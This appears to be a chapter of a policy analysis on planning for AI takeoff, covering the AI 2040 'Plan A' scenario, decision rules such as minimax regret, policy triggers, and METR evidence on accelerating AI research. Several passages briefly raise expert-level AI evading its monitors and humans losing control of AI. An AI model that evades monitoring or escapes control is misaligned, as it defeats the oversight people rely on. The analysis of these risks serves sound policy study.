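The longest test of this kind so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence by ten years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it as what they think should happen and consider "plausible enough to aim for". The main events are:

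| Date | Event in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law, which barely affects the race |
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to slow down |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without the agreement |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better AI in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that both governments raise together |
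| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at roughly the level of top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | AI systems that people have come to trust take over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

The agreement depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies design or make the chips that advanced AI needs, so inspectors can track new ones from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Each country then puts its chips in data centres that the other can inspect.

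Companies have to publish their research, including how they train each model, but not the models' weights. Customers' conversations with AI stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that openness would make cheating easier to spot, let outside scientists look for signs of misalignment, and help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the best AI.

The authors compare this with four other courses the United States might take:

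| Plan | What the United States does | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up part of its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Slows down for about a decade under mutual inspection | Yes |
| S | Stops developing more capable AI | Yes |

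Their case against Plan S is mostly about how long agreements last. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades but eventually lapsed, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. If a complete halt collapsed after ten years, the race would resume with little progress in alignment research. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes them as saying that readers should prefer Plan S if they expect a deal to be stable and doubt that slightly better AI would help with safety.

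Plan A also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so a race that resumed later would be faster. To prevent this, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its data centres before its rival could seize them.

### A recommendation with predictions in it

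Plan A calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it presents the effects it describes as predictions. These are conditional forecasts because they assume the plan is adopted.

Nobody is likely to be able to score forecasts that depend on Plan A, because the plan will probably not happen. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan's team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it happens. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone on the team's side puts the chance that the agreement would have dissolved or badly degraded by 2040 at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2.5–10% chance that countries adopt such a deal and keep it in good order until 2040. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A, but recommends it because he thinks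 the alternatives are worse.

It is also hard to separate the recommendation from the predictions. The authors assume that the United States chooses well, and they try to have every other country behave realistically. But American leaders have to keep choosing well for 11 years after signing the agreement, for example by setting up a generous dividend for citizens and raising the ceiling on AI at the right speed. If they failed to pay the dividend and the public turned against the agreement, the authors could say that their assumption had not held.

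Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A before publication, made a similar criticism. He called it an optimistic forecast and said readers could not easily tell which parts were goals and which the authors had included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had this difficulty. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement helps, but most people who discuss Plan A will not have read the main text, let alone the supplements. The website's description for search engines is "a detailed forecast and recommendation".

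### Objections to the economics

Although the plan is presented as a slowdown, it forecasts startlingly fast economic growth. World output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then have to cap growth at one doubling a year. The US dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for very rapid falls in prices.

In *Superintelligence soon*, the economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) argues that the economic case is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He adapts the old rule that a witness who lies about one thing may be disbelieved about everything. He thinks people can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is plainly absurd.

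Other economic modelling suggests much slower growth than Plan A does. A RAND analysis compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, and RAND meant this as an upper bound on the benefits. An economy that grows at 6% a year doubles in about 12 years, compared with little more than one year in Plan A.

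Mowshowitz agrees that the growth forecast is probably optimistic but thinks, like the journalist Shakeel Hashim, that slower growth would not change the recommendations much. They are right about some recommendations, such as inspecting data centres. The case for inspections depends on how dangerous AI is, and AI could become very dangerous while the economy grew at 5%. A bad growth forecast also has no bearing on whether inspectors can count chips, and unlike a witness's lie, it does not show a willingness to deceive.

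Other parts of the plan do need the growth. A dividend of $25,000 for every American would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the US economy now produces. The plan also relies on abundance to keep voters and foreign governments content with the agreement. If AI took most jobs without making the country several times richer, the agreement might not survive the next election. hardlyworking1, who admires the plan, wishes it included more on what happens if AI progresses more slowly than expected.

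### Objections to the agreement

Some critics think the plan would fail in the opposite way, because AI would move too fast for it. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that the world could not have millions of AI systems at the level of top experts for years without producing superintelligence or losing control of them. The team replied that researchers using legal chips would work in full view, and that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement. They put the chance of such a project reaching the level of top experts undetected by 2040 at around 10%. This addresses the worry about secret projects better than the one about control, since expert-level AI might evade its monitors without anyone building a secret data centre.

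Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, worries about "dry tinder." Under the plan, countries would build far more computing power while they hold AI back, and they could use it to race if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it ten times as fast. With 100 times as much, a step from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 might take five weeks.

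The plan to destroy the new data centres is meant to prevent this. Kokotajlo calls it a fail-safe and says Plan A could do without it at greater risk. But if the agreement has about a 50% chance of failing or badly degrading by 2040, the fail-safe could easily be needed. According to hardlyworking1, Larsen accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if inspection works, the means of destroying them are reliable, and moving quickly brings large benefits. Anyone who doubts one of these conditions has a good reason to prefer a version of the plan with less construction.

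Whether China would sign is also disputed. Some critics think it would accept equality with the United States in AI but never an agreement that kept it permanently behind, and that Americans would insist on staying ahead. The authors think China would gain from a deal because it is losing the race. Mowshowitz expects terms acceptable to both countries to be hard to find, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

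An outside reader of the announcement needed only a few hours to notice that the authors never consider the US government taking over the AI companies. The government has legal powers that might allow this, and promising it could be popular for a candidate in an election dominated by AI. Scenario scrutiny should reveal omissions like this.

By August, Kokotajlo also regretted that Congress does little of importance in the scenario before the agreement with China. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would probably be easier to pass and would make an agreement more likely. The order of events matters more now that some readers treat the scenario as a legislative programme. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, for instance, calls it "a clear set of policy recommendations" that the US government should try to implement. Someone who followed the scenario's dates would put the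 treaty first and major domestic laws afterwards, which Kokotajlo no longer advises.

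## Choosing a strategy across several takeoff scenarios

A government that has written scenarios for slow and fast takeoffs still has to choose one set of policies before it knows which takeoff will happen, if any. Decision theory offers several rules for making this choice, and they can lead to different strategies even when applied to the same scenarios and the same estimates of how each strategy would turn out.

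### Four decision rules applied to one table

Suppose a government takes three scenarios seriously: a plateau, in which AI stays near its present level; a gradual takeoff that lasts more than a decade; and a rapid takeoff that lasts less than a year.

The government can prepare early, by licensing AI developers and limiting their largest training runs from now on. It can wait until something goes wrong. Or it can prepare cheaply and set triggers, which means drafting the laws and training inspectors now but imposing the limits only if a particular event occurs. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better:

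| Strategy | Plateau | Gradual takeoff | Rapid takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Prepare cheaply, with triggers | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The best-known rule is to choose the strategy with the highest expected value. For each strategy, the government multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. If the three scenarios are equally likely, preparing early has an expected value of about 5.7, waiting 5.3 and the trigger plan 6.7.

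Other probabilities can give other answers. Suppose that only a plateau and a rapid takeoff are possible, and let *p* be the chance of a rapid takeoff. The expected values are then:

- Prepare early: 4(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 4 + 2*p*
- Wait: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*
- Prepare cheaply, with triggers: 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 8 − 4*p*

Waiting is best if *p*, the chance of a rapid takeoff, is below one-third, the trigger plan is best if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and early preparation is best if it is higher. Two officials who put the chance at 40% and 60% can therefore agree on the trigger plan, but a colleague who puts it at 75% will want to prepare early.

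A very cautious government might compare strategies only by their worst outcomes. That rule eliminates waiting, which can yield 0, but leaves the other two strategies tied, since the lowest payoff of each is 4. Under the same rule, a strategy that yielded 5 in every scenario would beat the trigger plan, even though the trigger plan yields 8 in two of the three scenarios.

Minimax regret is less gloomy. Regret is the gap between what a strategy yields in a scenario and what the best strategy for that scenario would have yielded. The government works out the largest regret each strategy could cause and picks the strategy for which this is smallest:

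| Strategy | Plateau | Gradual takeoff | Rapid takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare cheaply, with triggers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The trigger plan wins easily, and nobody had to estimate a probability. Oddly, though, the government's choice under this rule can change when someone adds an option it has no intention of taking. Suppose an adviser adds a permanent halt to AI development, which yields 0 in a plateau, 0 in a gradual takeoff and 11 in a rapid one. The halt's largest regret is 10, so it loses. But it raises the best possible result in a rapid takeoff from 6 to 11, which raises the trigger plan's largest regret from 2 to 7. Early preparation now wins, because its largest regret is still 6.

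By a "robust" strategy, planners usually mean one that achieves a minimum acceptable result in as many scenarios as possible, even if it is best in none. If the minimum is 4, early preparation and the trigger plan both meet it in every scenario. If the minimum is 5, no strategy does, because early preparation falls short in a plateau and the other two fall short in a rapid takeoff. Since the result depends so heavily on the minimum, planners should base it on something real, such as how much damage a country could recover from.

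### When the triggers fire too late

The case for the trigger plan depends on the government noticing a rapid takeoff early enough to act. If it does not, the plan yields 0 in that scenario instead of 4. Its largest regret rises to 6, the same as for the other two strategies, and early preparation now has the best worst case. If only a plateau and a rapid takeoff are possible, early preparation has a higher expected value than the trigger plan once the chance of a rapid takeoff exceeds 40%. Even below that threshold, there is no reason to choose the trigger plan, because waiting does better in a plateau and equally badly in a rapid takeoff.

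Most real triggers would fall somewhere between always firing in time and never doing so. If a trigger has an even chance of firing in time, the trigger plan yields an average of 2 in a rapid takeoff, and early preparation has the higher expected value once the probability of a rapid takeoff exceeds 50%.

If the trigger fires in a plateau, the government imposes the limits unnecessarily and scores about 4, as it would have by preparing early. On these figures, a false alarm and a missed alarm each lose 4 points, so the government should act when it thinks an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong. If a missed alarm lost 12 points, the government should act whenever the chance that the alarm is right is above 25%.

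### Shell's phantom scenarios

Shell's planners used regret to deal with managers who thought the company was preparing too soon. In early 1973 the economy was booming, and many executives did not want to slow the building of refineries and tankers. The planners therefore wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five and 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared early. Wack explains that they considered both scenarios illusions, because they had ruled out the only events that could have caused such a delay: a huge oil discovery in a country able to spend the revenue, or a seizure of the producers by the consuming countries.

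The delays came from Shell's own business. Bringing a new oil facility into service typically took five years, and paying it off took 15. A manager thinking of suspending a refinery could therefore see what Shell would lose if demand kept growing during construction, or until the refinery had paid for itself.

AI planners could choose which delays to test in the same way. Suppose a government needs three years to set up an inspectorate, and its limits on training runs would last for ten. It should ask how much it would regret these measures if takeoff came three or ten years later than expected. Testing these delays is probably more useful than testing the range of dates forecasters currently give, since forecasters have moved those dates by years within a few months.

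Shell's planners used the phantom scenarios only to measure how much they would regret preparing too soon. That was enough because they had no doubt that the shock would come. People planning for AI also need a scenario in which takeoff begins before they are ready, to test the effects of preparing too late.

### Adaptive plans and RAND's triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to do later and which observations would trigger the later steps. The UK Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary, for example, ties decisions about London's flood defences to how fast the sea is rising, so the agency can bring those decisions forward if the rise speeds up.

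Waiting for evidence has a drawback when other people are also making plans, because they may act first. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Smit and Moraitis on "option games", which combine scenarios with an estimate of what the ability to wait is worth and an analysis of what rivals will do. An airport can expand in stages and stop if passengers don't come, but a mining company that waits before bidding for a competitor may lose it to another buyer. AI regulation partly resembles both cases, because a government that delays learns more about AI but may have less influence over companies and countries that have already committed themselves.

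Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments worth making on any timeline, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only on some timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. They would also use different evidence to decide when to start different policies. Security measures should start when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are signs of displacement, though legislators would need to set up the benefits and retraining programmes years beforehand.

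Two proposed triggers for revisiting slower scenarios are the automation of more than half of AI research and AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own.

By the standard benchmark, AI is close to the software trigger. METR published its latest evaluation of public models on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best of these models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, public models will be able to finish two-week tasks in early March 2027. A company whose internal models are four months ahead of its public ones probably has models that can do so already.

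Data from real work lead to a very different estimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a task length of 16 minutes for OpenAI's models at an 80% success rate inside the company. Two working weeks are 300 times as long, so reaching that length would take about two and a half years even if the figure also doubled every 3.6 months. METR's charts use success rates of 50% or 80%, and the task length depends heavily on which is chosen. RAND's trigger specifies neither the success rate nor the kind of work, so officials could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met.

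The benchmark is also imprecise. In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, but the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could complete. METR has since added much longer tasks.

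AI has probably not yet automated more than half of AI research, at least on the evidence from Anthropic. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up there, but this is not the share of research that AI has automated. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, but also if AI automated nothing and helped every researcher work twice as fast. METR found that AI was helping mainly by assisting people, according to findings Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. That suggests people still do much of the work that requires judgement.

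This may not last long. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

Even a precise version of the research trigger could fire too late. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it. If Anthropic is making two years of progress in one, a government waiting for AI to do more than half of the research has already lost much of the time it was counting on.

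Sarma and colleagues would have such indicators trigger a reassessment, and warn against using them as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. Their approach is reasonable, but a reassessment takes time, and the trigger plan scored 4 points in a rapid takeoff only because the government acted quickly. As a compromise, the government could make a few minor, reversible steps automatic, such as sending inspectors to a laboratory, and decide on major ones through a reassessment with a deadline.

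### Whether outsiders would notice in time

The best evidence about AI is inside a few companies, where most people can't check it. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the safety of their companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an account of the report, describes these models as far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, tests of public models would show a plateau even during a rapid takeoff.

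Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in August, used heavily for coding and had no plans to release. By October Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that there had been one jump in capability and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

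Anthropic has its own threshold, the point at which AI helps it make two years of research progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

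METR disagreed with the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If research was going at twice its old speed, it made about as much progress in those weeks as it would once have made in seven months. Outsiders learned of METR's assessment only because Anthropic had invited METR to do the review.

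A government can allow for such delays by setting its trigger lower. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do projects that take a person 20 weeks, that the government hears of each advance four months late, and that it then needs six months to impose its limits. The trigger should then be the task length that AI reaches ten months before it becomes dangerous. That is about three weeks if task lengths double every 3.6 months, and about two working days if they double every 1.8 months. Planning for a fast takeoff therefore requires a very low trigger, which is more likely to fire in a plateau. If the trigger is low enough, the plan is effectively the same as preparing early.

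Shortening the delay would be better, and secrecy need not prevent it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. But a government using a trigger needs to know only whether AI has crossed the threshold, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. An evaluator with permanent access could give a government that answer within days. At present, Mother Jones notes, companies decide how much access evaluators get. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share measures of automation voluntarily, and suggest that companies agree on common measures or that governments arrange the sharing.

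Thresholds seem to work better when the company that sees the evidence also controls the response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI later announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is encouraging, but OpenAI was deciding when to sell a finished model. Stopping research because it has become too fast would cost a company much more, and outsiders might not know that it should have stopped.

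### Resilience or early restraint

People who agree that a strategy should be robust still disagree about which strategies are robust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that governments should aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They proposed building resilience through measures such as better cyber defences, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They opposed policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, because they think such policies are hard to enforce and make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies.

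Others think that resilience would come too late in a rapid takeoff and that AI developers should slow down now. On 12 September Dario Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, The Indian Express reports. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models, and Plan A would have the United States and China slow down together for about a decade. One of the main reasons for acting early, given by Rodriguez, is that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that a model is safe before relying on it.

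Much of the disagreement is about one cell of the payoff table, the payoff of resilience in a rapid takeoff. Suppose that resilience yields 8 in both a plateau and a gradual takeoff. If society can recover from whatever goes wrong in a rapid takeoff, resilience might yield 5 there, and its largest regret across the scenarios is 2. If a rapid takeoff ends in a permanent loss of control, resilience yields 0 there and its largest regret is 6.

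The payoffs of early restraint are also in dispute. Sarma and colleagues list drawbacks that are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Compliance favours large companies over start-ups, rules can hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If these drawbacks are large, restraint might yield 1 in a plateau instead of 4. In a rapid takeoff, a country that slows down alone may end up facing a rival's superintelligence. Restraint might then yield 2 instead of 6, which is worse than the trigger plan.

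The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. That weakens the case for relying entirely on resilience. But models still do badly on open-ended research tasks, which Kapoor said did not surprise him. If that weakness persists, takeoff could be slow enough for society to adapt.

Someone who can't decide between the two positions can still support government expertise, independent tests of AI systems and stronger cyber defences, which are useful on either view. Sarma and colleagues observe that if the scale of a possible catastrophe justifies every precaution, there is no limit to what a government should spend on precautions. So anyone proposing restraint should estimate what it would cost if AI progress plateaus, and anyone proposing resilience should explain how people would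 recover from a rapid takeoff.

### Robust in which scenarios?

A strategy is robust only with respect to a particular set of scenarios, and whoever chooses the set can often choose the winner. Removing one scenario at a time from the original table shows how this works:

| Scenario removed | Largest regret: prepare early | Largest regret: wait | Largest regret: triggers | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
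| None | 6 | 6 | 2 | Triggers |
| Plateau | 1 | 6 | 2 | Prepare early |
| Gradual takeoff | 6 | 6 | 2 | Triggers |
| Rapid takeoff | 6 | 2 | 2 | Wait or triggers |

Planners who leave out a scenario in effect give it a probability of zero, though they may believe they have avoided forecasting. If they leave out the plateau because AI has advanced so quickly in 2026, they will find that early preparation is robust. If they instead dismiss rapid takeoff as science fiction, they will find that waiting is as good as the trigger plan.

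Adding more scenarios does not solve this. Convergence Analysis points out that there is no single correct set of parameters for building them. It cites Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Their five variables produced 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they mostly tested the law against each variable separately. This misses combined effects. For instance, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if alignment is easy. Counting successes across all 486 combinations would not help much either, because the count depends on how finely someone has divided each variable.

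Nobody can list every scenario, but planners can show how much their choice depends on the ones they left out. They can repeat the calculation without each scenario in turn, as in the table, and ask opponents of the strategy to propose scenarios in which it fails. If they have a model, a computer search can also help them find failures. Planners can also ask how likely an excluded scenario would have to be to change the decision.

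If a planner thinks a plateau and a gradual takeoff are equally likely and leaves out a rapid takeoff, waiting and the trigger plan both have an expected value of 8. Adding even a 1% chance of a rapid takeoff makes the trigger plan better, if the triggers fire in time. If they fire too late, the two strategies remain tied however likely a rapid takeoff is.

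## Whether a changing process defeats scenario planning

Scenario writers describe the future using what they have learned from the past about what tends to cause what. AI may be unusual in changing the causes of its own progress, because AI systems now help to do AI research. If the causes change fast enough, a set of scenarios could be out of date before anyone uses it. How serious this problem is depends on the kind and speed of the change.

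### Steady trends, breaks and changing rules

Statisticians call a process stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. More precisely, the joint probability distribution of measurements taken at any set of times stays the same if all the times are shifted by any equal amount. In an unchanging climate, yearly rainfall would be roughly stationary. Rainfall would vary from year to year, but the chance of a very wet year would be the same in 2050 as in 1950.

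AI capability is not stationary, because it keeps rising, but a forecaster can still cope if it rises regularly. Let *H* be the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and suppose that

log₂ *H*(*t*) = *a* + *t*/*D* + *e*(*t*).

Here *a* is the starting level, *D* is the doubling time and *e* is random scatter around the trend. If *D* stays the same and the scatter is stationary, the forecaster can extend the trend. With a doubling time of seven months, for example, task lengths grow about 3.3-fold every year.

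A break is a change in the trend's parameters, such as a fall in the doubling time *D* from seven months to four. Old data then mislead, but a forecaster who notices the break can start again from the new trend. Forecasting is harder if the equation itself stops holding. For example, the doubling time might begin to depend on how capable AI already is, or a shortage of chips might start to limit research that had been limited by ideas. Data from before such a change may contain little information about the new relation.

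The distinction depends partly on the model. In the toy takeoff equation used earlier, each doubling can take less time than the last even though the equation never changes. Someone who tracked only the doubling time would see repeated breaks in the trend.

### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve for the system's chance of success against the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 it reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170:

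| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later starting dates give faster growth with either set of tasks, whereas the starting date should make little difference if the trend is steady.

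Some of the speed comes from the choice of tasks, though. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, compared with the earlier estimate of 89 days. It had added much longer tasks by then, so the difference probably does not mean that progress has slowed.

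A stricter test is to fit several curves to early data and see which best predicts later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models broke the trend by starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others.

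On individual measures, some steadily accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast future growth would be. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

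METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that more than a break is under way. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration and thought the main cause was AI's help with research. If so, AI capability has become an important input to its own growth. But METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only 1.3 times, or of three times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

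The break around 2024 is therefore fairly well established, at least for programming and mathematics. AI has probably since begun to change how research turns into progress at Anthropic, but it is much less clear that the same is true elsewhere.

Breaks in a trend are also hard to see at first. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, then after six months task lengths are only about 1.6 times what the old trend would have given. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so imprecise that Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was too early to tell. The strongest evidence then was one Anthropic model, Mythos, whose results might have come from an increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. Mowshowitz reports that even METR's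 team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

### Forecasts that kept falling short

Researchers' expectations have changed abruptly too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. A fourth survey, taken in December 2024, gave 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

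The 13-year shift shows a change in opinion, which does not necessarily mean that AI development changed. In the 2023 survey, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks also moved earlier, but by only one year on average, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. The answers depended heavily on wording. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both figures were still shorter than the 37 years in the previous survey, so wording does not explain the shift.

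If the respondents had been making full use of the evidence, nobody should have been able to predict which way their forecasts would shift in the next survey. All three revisions went in the same direction. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but forecasters with better records than the researchers made similar errors.

In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. Some of the forecasts were:

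| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
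| Economy-wide GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast no earlier than August 2025, and AI had passed it by the end of that year. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure about halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one, but the faster trend continued. In METR's figures, growth is 3.6-fold a year on the slow trend and 17-fold on the fast one. Their midpoint (a geometric mean) is about eightfold, which is wrong whichever trend holds.

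A planner could have written one scenario for each trend and prepared for both. This is an advantage over a single estimate, but only if somebody thinks of the right scenario and others keep it in the set. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But in November 2026, a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

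### The objection, premise by premise

The case against using scenarios for such a process runs as follows:

1. Scenarios rest on beliefs about causes, which people learn from the past.
2. AI development changes those causes, partly by automating its own research.
3. The causes change faster than planners can write scenarios and act on them.
4. Scenarios about AI are therefore out of date before anyone uses them.

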